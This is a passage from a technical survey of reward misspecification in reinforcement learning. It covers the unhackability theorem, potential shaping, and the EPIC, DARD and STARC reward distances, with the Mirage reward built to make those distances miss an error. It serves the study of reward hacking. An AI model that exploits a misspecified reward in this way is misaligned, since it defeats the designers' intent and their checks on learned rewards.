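Suppose that cleaning each of the three rooms is truly worth 1, but the designer leaves out the kitchen, so the specified reward values the attic and bedroom at 1 each and the kitchen at 0. This is unhackable if the robot picks a set of rooms to clean. Switching to a set with a higher specified value adds at least 1 to the true value, and losing the kitchen subtracts at most 1, so the true value never falls. If the designer rewards only the attic, however, switching from the bedroom and kitchen to the attic alone raises the specified value from 0 to 1 but lowers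 the true value from 2 to 1. As a rule of thumb, a designer can leave details out if all of them together matter no more than any single detail that remains.

This changes when the robot can randomise. If the specified reward leaves out only the kitchen, cleaning the kitchen alone has a specified return of 0 and a true return of 1. Cleaning the whole house one time in six and otherwise doing nothing has a specified return of 0.33 and a true return of 0.5. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the specified return and halves the true one, so the rewards are hackable.

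The same argument works in general. Two non-constant rewards that are unhackable must share a best policy and a worst policy. Suppose the agent tosses a weighted coin at the start and follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both returns rise steadily from their minimum to their maximum. For any other policy, there is therefore a value of λ at which the mixture has the same true return, and a value at which it has the same specified return. If those values differ, a mixture with λ between them has a higher return than the policy under one reward and a lower return under the other, which would make the rewards hackable. The two values must therefore be equal for every policy, so the rewards order all policies in the same way.

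This proof needs an agent that remembers the result of its coin toss. An agent without memory would have to toss again at every step, and in a corridor it would wander instead of walking steadily left or right. Skalse and colleagues prove the result for agents without memory too, using the fact that returns are linear in the visit counts. If two linear functions increase in different directions, then from any point with some room around it, some small step raises one and lowers the other. Over all stochastic policies, a non-constant specified reward is therefore unhackable only if it orders policies exactly as the true reward does. Combined with Skalse and Abate's theorem, this means a designer can safely change the true reward only by scaling, shaping and redistribution.

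The theorem still holds if we exclude bad policies by considering only those whose specified return is within some fixed distance of the best. It also holds if we consider only policies that are almost deterministic, because both sets contain policies that can change slightly in any direction without leaving the set.

Allowing only a finite number of policies, for instance only deterministic ones, does help. For any true reward there is then a non-constant specified reward that is unhackable without having the same ordering, provided that at least two of the policies have different visit counts. Such a reward can be found by gradually changing the true reward and stopping when two policies tie, just before they would swap places. However, it may be possible to make only a few policies tie without making them all tie. In a problem with two states and two actions there are four deterministic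 policies, and Skalse and colleagues found that forcing any three of them to tie makes all four equal.

### Is unhackability too strict?

*Correlated Proxies* calls the definition "clearly too restrictive", and Skalse and colleagues themselves describe it as arguably too strict. One reason is that the definition ignores the size of the loss. Ana's reward for the yard counts as hackable whether the true reward is Carla's or Ben's, although the regret is about twenty times larger if it is Carla's. Skalse and colleagues suggest counting only reversals where the loss exceeds some threshold.

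The definition also ignores how likely an agent is to encounter the policies in question. An agent may never try some policies that have a low specified return and a very high true return. In Skalse and colleagues' example, an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it hardly matters that its reward would rank this below clean dishes. Simple policies of this kind are more worrying because an agent might find them early in training and do well by the true reward. Its developers would then trust the specified reward before further training made things worse. A better definition would weight each reversal by the chance that training passes through it, but that requires a theory of which policies training tends to produce.

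Later work mostly uses weaker conditions. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the definition of a hackable reward from *Correlated Proxies*, which considers specified rewards that correlate with the true reward on a reference policy's behaviour. Such a reward is hackable if its optimal policy has a lower true return than the reference policy. If the reference robot cleans one room, the reward that leaves out the kitchen is not hackable, because any policy that is optimal under it cleans at least two rooms.

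Unhackability is of little use as a test for individual rewards, since practically every handwritten or learned reward would fail it. It is more useful as an impossibility result. The theorem shows that, for agents with a full range of stochastic policies, a designer can't write a reward for a narrow task that leaves out most of what people value but never conflicts with it. Any guarantee must then come from something else, such as a restricted set of policies, a limit on how hard the agent optimises, or a bound on how much true reward a reversal can lose. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and checking that policy before deployment. They also stress that a hackable reward won't necessarily lead to hacking, and they noted in 2022 that developers could usually avoid it in practice with some care.

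### Equal optimal policies, unequal learning

All of these standards compare policies but not how an agent finds them. Many learning algorithms keep an estimate of how good each action is and update it with experience. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with estimates based on the potential. Shaping therefore works like a hint about which states are good, which can help or mislead the agent as it learns.

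The ideal hint is the return that the best policy would obtain from each state. In the yard, this is 4.58 at the start; 6.2, 8 and 10 in the dirt cells; and 10 on the grass. With these values as potentials, every move along the dirt path earns exactly 0 and stepping onto the grass earns −1.58, so the robot immediately learns how much return its mistake loses. But a designer would have to solve the problem first to find these values.

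Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured the effect of more realistic hints. Their agents had to cross a small grid to reach a goal, through a single gap in a line of lava or in a wall, and saw only the cells near them. Without shaping, an agent earned a reward only at the goal. The potentials were based on the distance to the goal, either in a straight line or along the shortest path around obstacles. Each combination of task, potential and field of view had ten training runs. These are the results for the lava task:

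| Potential | Average success over training, 7×7 view | Average success over training, 5×5 view | Early deaths in lava, 7×7 view | Early deaths in lava, 5×5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.44 | 22.5% | 18.7% |
| Straight line | 0.45 | 0.45 | 53.3% | 58.2% |
| Shortest path | 0.84 | 0.79 | 28.9% | 43.0% |

Agents learned faster with the shortest-path potential than with no shaping, for both fields of view. The evidence was borderline with the larger view (*p* = 0.0499) and stronger with the smaller one (*p* = 0.007). The straight-line potential gave no clear benefit, and agents using it died in the lava more than twice as often early in training.

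The deaths occurred because final states must have zero potential. The potential was −1 at the start and rose towards 0 at the goal, but it also had to be 0 in the lava, because falling in ends the run. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava earned a shaping reward of about 0.5, against at most 0.12 for a step towards the goal. Dying is never optimal, because the shaping rewards over a whole run add up to the same discounted total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, but an agent that has only begun to learn reacts to the immediate reward.

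On the easier task, the one with a wall, three of the ten agents with the shortest-path potential and the smaller field of view never learned to reach the goal and went round in loops until time ran out. All ten agents without shaping succeeded with the same field of view. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was a small bonus that this potential adds at every step far from the goal. They shifted the potential so that the bonus became a penalty, but two of ten new agents still failed, so the bonus alone cannot explain the failures. With so few runs, the failures may partly be chance, and the difference in average success between the shortest-path potential and no shaping was not statistically significant on this task.

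## Can the gap be measured without training an agent?

The usual way to check a learned reward is to train a policy on it and watch how the policy behaves. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method, where a rollout is one recorded run of a policy. When the policy behaves badly, we can't tell whether the reward was wrong or the training algorithm failed to maximise it. For example, some of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's agents never learned to reach the goal, although their shaped reward had the same optimal policies as the original.

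Good behaviour is also ambiguous evidence about a reward, because a strong training algorithm can hide differences between rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which language models write reward code for simulated robots. It uses a modest training algorithm on some of its benchmarks, because a stronger one solves several of the tasks under almost any reasonable reward.

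The training algorithm also matters for chatbots. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses a language model currently produces, training raises the true reward only slowly. A more accurate reward model can therefore raise the true reward more slowly than a less accurate one, and a reward model that works well for training one language model can work poorly for another.

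Training a policy for every candidate reward is also slow, and testing those policies can be dangerous in driving or healthcare, as Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) point out in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*. A meaningful distance calculated from the two reward functions alone would avoid these problems.

### EPIC: removing the shaping

Gleave and colleagues proposed such a distance in 2020, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). EPIC first converts each of the two rewards into a canonical form, which is the same for all rewards that differ only by potential shaping. It then measures how strongly the two canonical forms correlate.

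The canonical form of a reward *R* is

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here *s*, *a* and *s′* are the transition in question, while *A* is a random action and *S* and *S′* are random states, all drawn independently. The formula is easier to read if we write *m*(*s*) for the average reward of a step that begins in *s*, and *M* for the average of *m* over all states:

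$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma M$$

Shaping with a potential Φ subtracts Φ(*s*) from the reward of every step that begins in *s*. This lowers *m*(*s*) by the same amount, so subtracting *m*(*s*) cancels the change. Adding γ*m*(*s′*) cancels the potential of the next state in the same way, and the final term removes the leftover constant.

Suppose a delivery robot is always at either a depot or a shop, and at each step it can stay or drive to the other place. The true reward is 4 for driving from the depot to the shop and 0 otherwise. One designer shapes this reward with a potential of 2 at the depot and 0 at the shop. Another pays 4 for every step that ends at the shop, so the robot drives there once and parks. With γ = 0.5 and both states equally likely, the rewards and their canonical forms are:

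| Move | True | Shaped | Parking | Canonical: true and shaped | Canonical: parking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot to shop | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Stay at depot | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1.5 | −2 |
| Shop to depot | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Stay at shop | 0 | 0 | 4 | −0.5 | 2 |

Under the true reward, steps from the depot earn 2 on average and steps from the shop earn 0, so *M* is 1. The canonical value of driving from the depot to the shop is 4 + 0.5 × 0 − 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. Under the shaped reward, all three averages are 0.5, and the canonical value of the same move is again 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.5.

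### EPIC: comparing what is left

The second step uses the Pearson correlation ρ, which is 1 if two lists of numbers rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exactly opposed. The Pearson distance turns this into a number between 0 and 1:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2)=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Correlation ignores positive scaling, so EPIC does too. Unrelated rewards have a distance of about 0.71 and opposite rewards a distance of 1.

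In the delivery example, both canonical forms average zero, so their correlation is the sum of the products of matching entries, 4, divided by the square root of the product of their sums of squares, 5 × 16. That gives ρ = 0.45 and a distance of 0.53 between the true reward and the parking reward. The distance between the true reward and its shaped version is 0. If we correlated the raw rewards instead of the canonical forms, the harmless shaped version would be 0.34 from the true reward, not far below the parking reward's 0.46.

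The example gives all four moves equal weight. In general, the user of EPIC must choose a coverage distribution, which sets how much each transition counts in the correlation. Large problems have too many transitions to list, so the calculation uses a sample, often recorded from some policy's behaviour.

EPIC is a pseudometric, so the distance between two rewards is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. This helps when the true reward is hard to evaluate, for instance because it requires human judgement. If a stand-in is within 0.1 of the true reward and a learned reward is within 0.05 of the stand-in, the learned reward is within 0.15 of the true one.

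### The regret bound and the price of K

Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret. If π̂ is an optimal policy for the specified reward, then

$$\text{regret}(\hat\pi)\le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_{\text{true}}\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\;D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_{\text{true}},R_{\text{spec}})$$

where ‖*R*_true‖₂ measures the overall size of the true reward. The factor *K* measures how well the coverage distribution fits the two optimal policies, the one for the true reward and the one for the specified reward. At every time step, neither policy may be more than *K* times as likely to make a transition as the coverage distribution is to sample it. The theorem applies to any transition function for which such a *K* exists, including that of an environment nobody has tested.

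The delivery robot's best policies make one move with certainty at each step, and the coverage distribution gives each move a probability of a quarter, so *K* is 4. The bound on the parking reward's regret is then above 100. The actual regret from the depot is 1.33, and no policy's regret can exceed 5.33, so the bound gives no information at this distance.

*K* grows quickly with the size of the problem. If the coverage distribution is uniform over all combinations of state, action and next state, *K* can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 40,000 on a ten-by-ten grid with four actions. For that grid, with γ = 0.99 and a true reward of size 1, guaranteeing a regret below 1 would require an EPIC distance below about 0.000000016. A distribution that includes only the roughly 400 moves the agent can make reduces *K* a hundredfold. The required distance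 would still be far below the sampling error in Gleave and colleagues' experiments, where even the most careful estimates had confidence intervals up to 0.006 wide. Regret does vanish as the distance goes to zero, but the theorem can rarely be used to certify a particular reward.

A narrower coverage distribution lowers *K* only if it includes every transition that either optimal policy uses. If it leaves one out, no finite *K* exists and there is no guarantee. Finding out which transitions the policies use means training them, which EPIC was supposed to avoid.

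The bound is also one-sided, because a large distance does not imply a large regret. Gleave and colleagues note that no reward distance could guarantee this in every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies have the same return and regret is zero for any reward. (Skalse and colleagues later built distances for a known environment that bound the worst-case regret from both sides.)

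### Two simpler distances

Gleave and colleagues compared EPIC with two alternatives. One of them, episode return correlation, computes the return of each complete run under both rewards and converts the correlation between the returns into a Pearson distance. This works if every run begins in the same state. If the starting state varies, shaping lowers each run's return by the potential of its starting state, and a large potential can outweigh the rest of the return. Two unrelated rewards will then have almost perfectly correlated returns if the same large potential is added to both, and two copies of one reward will look opposed if opposite potentials are added to them.

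The other alternative, nearest point in the equivalence class, takes all the rewards equivalent to the first and finds the one that differs least from the second on individual transitions. It then divides this difference by the distance between the second reward and the nearest reward that consists only of shaping. The result can depend on which reward comes first. In all but small problems, finding the nearest rewards requires a neural network, and the rewards it finds may not be the nearest. Both distances are then overestimated, so their ratio may be too high or too low. In simulations of walking and hopping robots, the ratio often exceeded 1, its theoretical maximum.

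Return correlation and the nearest-point distance both failed on a simple task in which an agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach the middle. For a pair of equivalent rewards, they gave distances of 0.56 and 0.58, while EPIC gave a distance below 0.001. A quick version of EPIC completed 25 comparisons on this task in 17 seconds, while the nearest-point method took over eight hours and training policies took over four.

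Return correlation did better than EPIC in one case, a hopping robot. EPIC gave a distance of about 0.71 between every running reward and every backflipping reward, while return correlation gave smaller distances when both rewards favoured the same direction of travel. Gleave and colleagues consider return correlation a useful supplement but warn against relying on it alone.

### The PointMaze experiment

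Gleave and colleagues tested whether EPIC predicts behaviour in PointMaze, a task in which a point must move around a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards in four ways from data generated with the true reward: by regression on the true reward's values, from preferences between short runs, and by two versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. The adversarial method trains a reward to distinguish a policy's behaviour from an expert's, while training the policy to earn that reward.

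They then trained new agents on each reward, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved, and measured the agents' true returns. The coverage distribution came from an agent acting at random, an expert, or a mixture that occasionally switched between the two.

| Reward | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | EPIC, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
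| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, the distances separated success from failure under all three coverage distributions, even for the changed maze, which was not used to calculate them. The nearest-point distance was much less stable. Under random behaviour, it was 96 times as large for the state-only adversarial reward as for the preference reward, but only twice as large under expert behaviour.

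The adversarial rewards also show the weakness of judging a reward by watching a policy. The policies trained alongside these rewards reached returns of −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze, about as good as agents trained on the true reward. Anyone who watched only those policies would have approved both rewards, but new agents trained from scratch on the same rewards did very badly.

However, four learned rewards in one kind of maze are a small test, and they fall into two widely separated groups. Within the better group, the preference reward was further from the true reward than the regression reward was, yet its agents earned higher returns in the changed maze. They even did better than agents trained on the true reward, so some of these differences must come from how easy each reward is to learn from. Gleave and colleagues also measured distance and regret repeatedly while the rewards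 were being learned, and the two followed each other closely.

### Mirage and the choice of coverage

The last row of the table is Mirage, a reward that Gleave and colleagues designed to make these distances fail. It is identical to the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives more reward than the true goal does. An agent acting at random rarely reaches that spot, and an expert heading for the goal has no reason to go there.

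Under random behaviour, Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017, half that of the regression reward. Under expert behaviour it was 0.00005, which made the two rewards practically indistinguishable. Yet agents trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained on the worst adversarial reward. The distance was large, at 0.397, only under a mixture of the two behaviours, because the expert's actions often took the agent round the wall and the random actions then made it stray from the goal.

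This is consistent with the regret bound. The best policy under Mirage heads for the false goal, which expert behaviour almost never reaches, so *K* is very large. But the tiny distance doesn't show how large *K* is. Even the estimate under random behaviour was unreliable, with a confidence interval from 0.003 to 0.035.

Gleave and colleagues note that any method that treats the reward as a black box, including the rollout method, gives information only about the transitions it samples. They recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions. When they confined a randomly moving agent to a small square away from the goal, the regression reward, which trains good agents, measured further from the true reward than one of the adversarial rewards (0.705 against 0.558). Coverage can also be too broad, because if a distribution includes every imaginable jump, most of its samples are impossible transitions.

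The mixture succeeded partly because an expert that sometimes wandered could reach the false goal. Someone checking an unfamiliar reward doesn't know where its errors are, and a mixture of this kind could miss an error that takes a long and skilful sequence of actions to reach. Training a policy on the reward would reinforce the actions that lead to that error.

### DARD: using the environment's dynamics

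The canonical form requires rewards for impossible transitions, whatever the coverage distribution, because it pairs states at random. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. A handwritten reward may assign this a sensible value, but a learned reward was not trained on anything like it, so its output is arbitrary.

Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance or DARD, keeps the Pearson distance but changes the averages in the canonical form:

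$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

The random state *S′* is now one that the agent could reach from *s* in one step, and *S″* is one that it could reach from *s′*. A transition model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, supplies both. Shaping still cancels, and the first two averages now use only moves the agent could make. The last average may pair states that no single action connects, but they are at least close together.

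Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances in Bouncing Balls, where an agent has to reach a goal without hitting moving balls, and in Reacher, where a robot arm has to touch a target. One test reward was equivalent to the true reward on possible transitions and random noise on impossible ones. DARD correctly gave it a distance of 0 in both tasks, while EPIC gave 0.64 and 0.53 under random behaviour. The results for learned rewards, also under random behaviour, were:

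| Task | Learned reward | EPIC | DARD | True return of trained agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls | Regression | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls | Preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
| Reacher | Regression | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Reacher | Preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

In Bouncing Balls, EPIC distances made two good rewards look almost unrelated to the true one. In Reacher, the preference reward was closer to the true reward than the regression reward was under EPIC, although agents trained on the preference reward earned less than half as much. DARD ranked the preference and regression rewards correctly in both tasks, but its distances poorly predict how much return is lost. In Reacher, the two distances differ by only 0.014, while the returns differ by about 50.

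DARD needs a transition model, and errors in the model can make different rewards look alike. It also assumes that the environment will work much the same way in deployment as it does in the model. EPIC, by contrast, compares rewards on moves that are impossible today but might become possible later. If a door is locked in training, EPIC can still compare the rewards for going through it, as long as the sample includes states on both sides. (Neither distance would have helped Alice, who had no lava states to sample.)

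DARD can also fail where EPIC works. In PointMaze, one small step earns nearly the same reward as the next, so DARD mostly compares noise. Wulfe and colleagues found that a regression reward in this environment had a DARD distance of 0.195, compared with 0.015 for EPIC. When they made each time step five times longer, so that neighbouring steps earned clearly different rewards, the DARD distance fell to 0.016.

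Skalse and colleagues add that no one has proved a regret bound for DARD, so two rewards might have a small DARD distance and a very large regret. Impossible transitions can still affect DARD through the last average. DARD also doesn't remove redistribution of reward over next states, even though this redistribution leaves the policy ordering unchanged in a known environment.

EPIC's averages assume that we can look up the reward of any transition, but a log of past behaviour contains rewards only for the transitions that happened. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) measured the effect of missing transitions in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, using eight states and a reward that was constant apart from random shaping. With complete data, one of EPIC's canonical values was the same in all 1,000 simulations, as it should be. Its standard deviation rose to 2.84 when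 about a third of the transitions were missing, and to 7.36 when 77% were missing. DARD varied less than EPIC, as did a new distance that Nyanhongo and colleagues designed for incomplete data.

### Reward models for images, code and text

Recent work has applied EPIC to rewards that large pretrained models produce. In *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned vision-language models that reward an agent according to how well the camera image matches a written goal. The fine-tuning trained the models to respect simple regularities, such as that a pole leaning left is as good as one leaning equally far right. The EPIC distance to the true reward fell in all four simulated tasks, with the largest drop from 0.43 to 0.28 and the smallest from 0.34 to 0.31. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations*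 (2025) uses EPIC distance as a training objective for a visual reward model.

The evidence is less encouraging for reward code written by language models. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measured the EPIC distance between such code and the reference rewards that come with standard robot tasks. On ten manipulation tasks, the average distances were about 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. But a smaller distance did not predict a better benchmark score. The rank correlation was −0.08 on the manipulation tasks and +0.08 on four movement tasks.

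One possible reason is that the coverage distribution came only from a competent policy, and Mirage looked perfect under that kind of coverage. Another is that the benchmark on the manipulation tasks counted successes rather than return under the reference reward, so a reward could differ from the reference and still train a policy that succeeds. PointMaze compared very good rewards with very bad ones, and distance may be much less informative among rewards that are all moderately good.

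Published applications of EPIC, DARD or STARC to the text reward models used to train chatbots are hard to find. The mathematics would be simple if we treated a whole response as a single action that ends the task. Shaping could then only add the same constant to every score for a given prompt. We could remove that constant by subtracting each prompt's average score, then correlate the two rewards' remaining scores.

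Choosing which responses to compare the rewards on would be the hard part. EPIC draws actions independently of states, so it would include irrelevant responses, such as a cake recipe in answer to a question about tax. Averaging over a chatbot's own responses to each prompt would avoid this, but those responses change during training, so the comparison could miss a Mirage-like error that only the trained chatbot would exploit. Outside benchmarks, there is also rarely a true reward to compare against. Even a distance of zero would not guarantee successful training. Dividing all of a reward model's scores by 1,000 leaves the correlation unchanged, but the scores then vary so little that training may slow down greatly.

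Researchers compare text reward models directly using other measures. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) ranks tokens (words or word fragments) by the score each reward model gives them and correlates the rankings. Models with the same pretrained base tended to be more alike, as in *Helping or Herding?*, and so did models from the same developer.

The most common test is accuracy, or how often a reward model gives the higher score to the response that people preferred. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that scores on its benchmark strongly predict how well a reward model picks the best of several finished responses. When the reward model was used to train a chatbot, the result also depended on whether the two came from the same family of models.

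*R-Align* (2026) examined reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. Their accuracy on one benchmark had a correlation of only 0.37 with the performance of the chatbots trained on them. However, all the accuracies lay between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range makes a strong correlation hard to detect. A score that also considered whether the reasons were sound had a correlation of 0.95 with chatbot performance.

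## Which measure guarantees that a close reward is safe to optimise?

Gleave and colleagues' regret bound for EPIC covers only optimal policies, but training usually stops before reaching one. A more useful guarantee would apply whenever an agent moves from one policy to another that scores higher under the specified reward. In *STARC* (Standardised Reward Comparison), Skalse and colleagues define such a guarantee and construct a family of distances that satisfy it.

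### How to compute a STARC metric

A STARC metric compares two rewards in a given environment, in three steps:

- Canonicalise: remove potential shaping and redistribution over next states from each reward.
- Normalise: divide each canonical reward by its length, so that positive scaling makes no difference.
- Measure: take the distance between the two results.

The length and the distance can each be defined by any norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a list of numbers. The L2 norm is the straight-line length, the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, and the L∞ norm is the largest absolute value. The length can also be the difference between the highest and lowest returns any policy can achieve.

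The canonicalisation has to be linear and may change a reward only by shaping and redistribution. It must also give two rewards the same canonical form exactly when these changes turn one into the other. EPIC's canonical form does not qualify, because it removes shaping but not redistribution. The version that Skalse and colleagues use in experiments is value-adjusted levelling (VAL):

$$c(R)(s,a,s')=\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S')-V^{\pi}(s)+\gamma V^{\pi}(S')\big]$$

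Here *V*^π(*s*) is the return that a fixed policy π collects under *R* when it starts in *s*, and the average is over the next states *S′* that the environment allows. Shaping with a potential Φ lowers *V*^π(*s*) by Φ(*s*), so the shaping cancels. Averaging removes redistribution. π can be any policy, such as one that acts at random, but it must be the same for both rewards.

The canonical value of an action is its advantage, meaning how much more the agent earns by taking that action once and then following π than by following π from the start. *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this way of adjusting a reward and shows that if π is optimal, no adjusted value is above zero. In the yard, for example, every move along the dirt path earned 0 and stepping onto the grass earned −1.58.

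The delivery robot earns 4 for driving from the depot to the shop under the true reward, and 4 for every step that ends at the shop under the parking reward. With γ = 0.5, a robot that acts at random has a true return of 3 from the depot and 1 from the shop, so VAL gives driving from the depot to the shop a canonical value of 4 − 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. Under the parking reward, the random robot's return is 4 from either place.

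| Move | True, canonical | Parking, canonical | True, normalised | Parking, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot to shop | 1.5 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Stay at depot | −1.5 | −2 | −0.67 | −0.5 |
| Shop to depot | 0.5 | −2 | 0.22 | −0.5 |
| Stay at shop | −0.5 | 2 | −0.22 | 0.5 |

The straight-line distance between the last two columns is 1.05. Skalse and Abate's standard STARC metric halves this distance to give a scale from 0 to 1, so the result here is 0.53. EPIC gave the same result because the random robot is equally likely to go to either place, and EPIC's averages also used equal probabilities. The two measures give different results when rewards also assign values to moves that cannot happen.

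### Soundness and completeness

Skalse and colleagues call a distance *d* sound if a small distance is enough to ensure low regret. Formally, there must be a constant *U* such that for any two rewards, and any policies π₁ and π₂ with *J*_spec(π₂) ≥ *J*_spec(π₁),

$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi_1)-J_{\text{true}}(\pi_2)\le U\cdot\Big(\max_\pi J_{\text{true}}(\pi)-\min_\pi J_{\text{true}}(\pi)\Big)\cdot d(R_{\text{true}},R_{\text{spec}})$$

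The left-hand side is the true return lost when the agent switches from π₁ to a policy whose return under the specified reward is at least as high. The bracket is the range of achievable true returns, so the bound limits the loss as a fraction of that range.

A distance is complete if a small distance is also necessary for low regret. This requires a positive constant *L* such that, for any two rewards, some such switch loses at least *L* times the range times the distance. Without completeness, a distance could be large for two rewards that are practically interchangeable.

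The delivery robot illustrates the worst switch. A policy of driving back and forth forever has a return of 5.33 under both rewards. Another policy chooses at random once, at the start, to park at the shop with probability two thirds or otherwise never leave the depot. Its return is also 5.33 under the parking reward, but its true return is 2.67. Switching from the first policy to the second loses half of the achievable range of true return, which runs from 0 to 5.33. Switching instead to the best policy under the parking reward loses a quarter of that range.

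Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC metric is sound and complete, so the distance between two rewards is zero exactly when they order all policies the same way.

### The geometry behind the proof

Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its discounted visit counts, one for every transition. The policy's return is the dot product of this point with the list of rewards. The points for all policies form a polytope, a shape with flat sides. For the delivery robot, the polytope is a triangle whose corners are the policies of staying at the depot, parking at the shop and driving back and forth.

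A reward is then an arrow, and policies further in the arrow's direction have higher returns. Shaping and redistribution change only the part of the arrow perpendicular to the plane of the triangle. This part adds the same amount to every policy's return, so it doesn't affect their ordering. Skalse and Abate show that removing it is a valid canonicalisation. Normalising then gives the two rewards' arrows the same length, so the distance between their tips depends on the angle between them.

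If the angle is small, the returns of any policy under the two normalised rewards differ by at most a constant times the distance. Switching to a policy that the specified reward favours can therefore lower the normalised true return by at most twice that amount. The reasoning is the same as for the bound of 2*e*/(1 − γ) for rewards that differ by at most *e* on every transition, and it is the core of the soundness proof.

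To prove completeness, suppose the arrows form an angle θ of at most 90 degrees. The polytope contains a ball of some diameter ε. Skalse and colleagues choose two policies on opposite sides of this ball that have equal specified returns. Their true returns then differ by ε times the length of the true reward's arrow times sin θ. Because the specified returns are equal, the agent has no reason to avoid the worse policy, and the true return it can lose grows with the angle.

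If two distances *d*₁ and *d*₂ are both sound and complete, they are bilipschitz equivalent, meaning that each is at most a constant multiple of the other. The worst-case loss, as a share of the range, is at least *L*₁*d*₁ and at most *U*₂*d*₂, so *d*₁ is at most *U*₂/*L*₁ times *d*₂. Swapping the two distances gives the bound in the other direction. The distances therefore approach zero together, but within these bounds one might put reward A closer to the true reward than reward B while the other puts B closer.

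### Why EPIC's regret bound is not enough

EPIC has a regret bound, which Skalse and colleagues extend from optimal policies to all pairs of policies. But they also prove that EPIC is unsound in every environment. These results are compatible because EPIC's bound is proportional to the size of the reward table, which can be huge even when the range of achievable returns is tiny.

This happens when most of a reward's size lies in redistribution. As originally defined, EPIC draws the next state independently of the action, so for the delivery robot it also includes four impossible moves, such as choosing to stay at the depot and ending up at the shop. Suppose both rewards assign 100 to the two impossible "stay" moves and −100 to the two impossible "drive" moves. On the possible moves, one reward is the true reward from before and the other is its negative.

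If all eight moves have equal weight, the EPIC distance between these rewards is 0.016, smaller than that of any learned reward in PointMaze. But an agent that maximises the second reward stays at the depot forever and loses the entire achievable return of 5.33. Replacing 100 with a large enough number would bring the EPIC distance as close to zero as we like without changing this loss. VAL excludes the impossible moves and gives the maximum distance of 1.

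EPIC's bound still holds in this example, but it only guarantees that the regret is below about 290. Skalse and colleagues argue that the absolute size of a loss means little, because it depends on the scale of the reward. An agent that loses almost all of the return it could have earned has suffered a large loss, however big the other numbers in the table are.

Gleave and colleagues' experiments are less exposed to this failure than EPIC's definition is. They correlated rewards over recorded transitions, which would exclude the impossible moves in this example and show that the rewards are opposites. However, Skalse and colleagues point out that using one distribution for the averages and another for the correlation invalidates some of EPIC's theoretical results.

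EPIC isn't complete either. Suppose one reward gives 4 if the robot tries to drive from the depot and succeeds, and 1 if it tries and fails. Another gives 1 for success and 4 for failure, and both give 0 for everything else. Both rank policies by how often the robot tries, however likely it is to succeed, so they order policies identically in every possible environment. But their EPIC distance is 0.62, close to the 0.71 between unrelated rewards.

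DARD, which uses the environment's transitions, has similar problems. Skalse and colleagues describe an environment with three states that the agent visits in a fixed loop whatever it does, and rewards that are zero at every step of the loop. All policies are equally good under these rewards, but two such rewards can have a positive DARD distance if they differ on impossible transitions. DARD's canonicalisation also does more than shape the reward, so it is unclear whether the canonicalised reward always keeps the original policy ordering. Applying the canonicalisation a second time can change the reward again.

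### Does the theory predict regret in experiments?

Skalse and colleagues tested 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and four actions. Each action had a non-negligible chance of leading to only about five of the states. Two rewards drawn at random are nearly always almost unrelated, so the researchers also created 16 steps between each pair, the first very similar to the starting reward. They then computed each measure's correlation with regret.

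The measures combined different canonical forms with different norms. These are some of the correlations:

| Canonical form | L2 norm for both steps | Best combination of norms |
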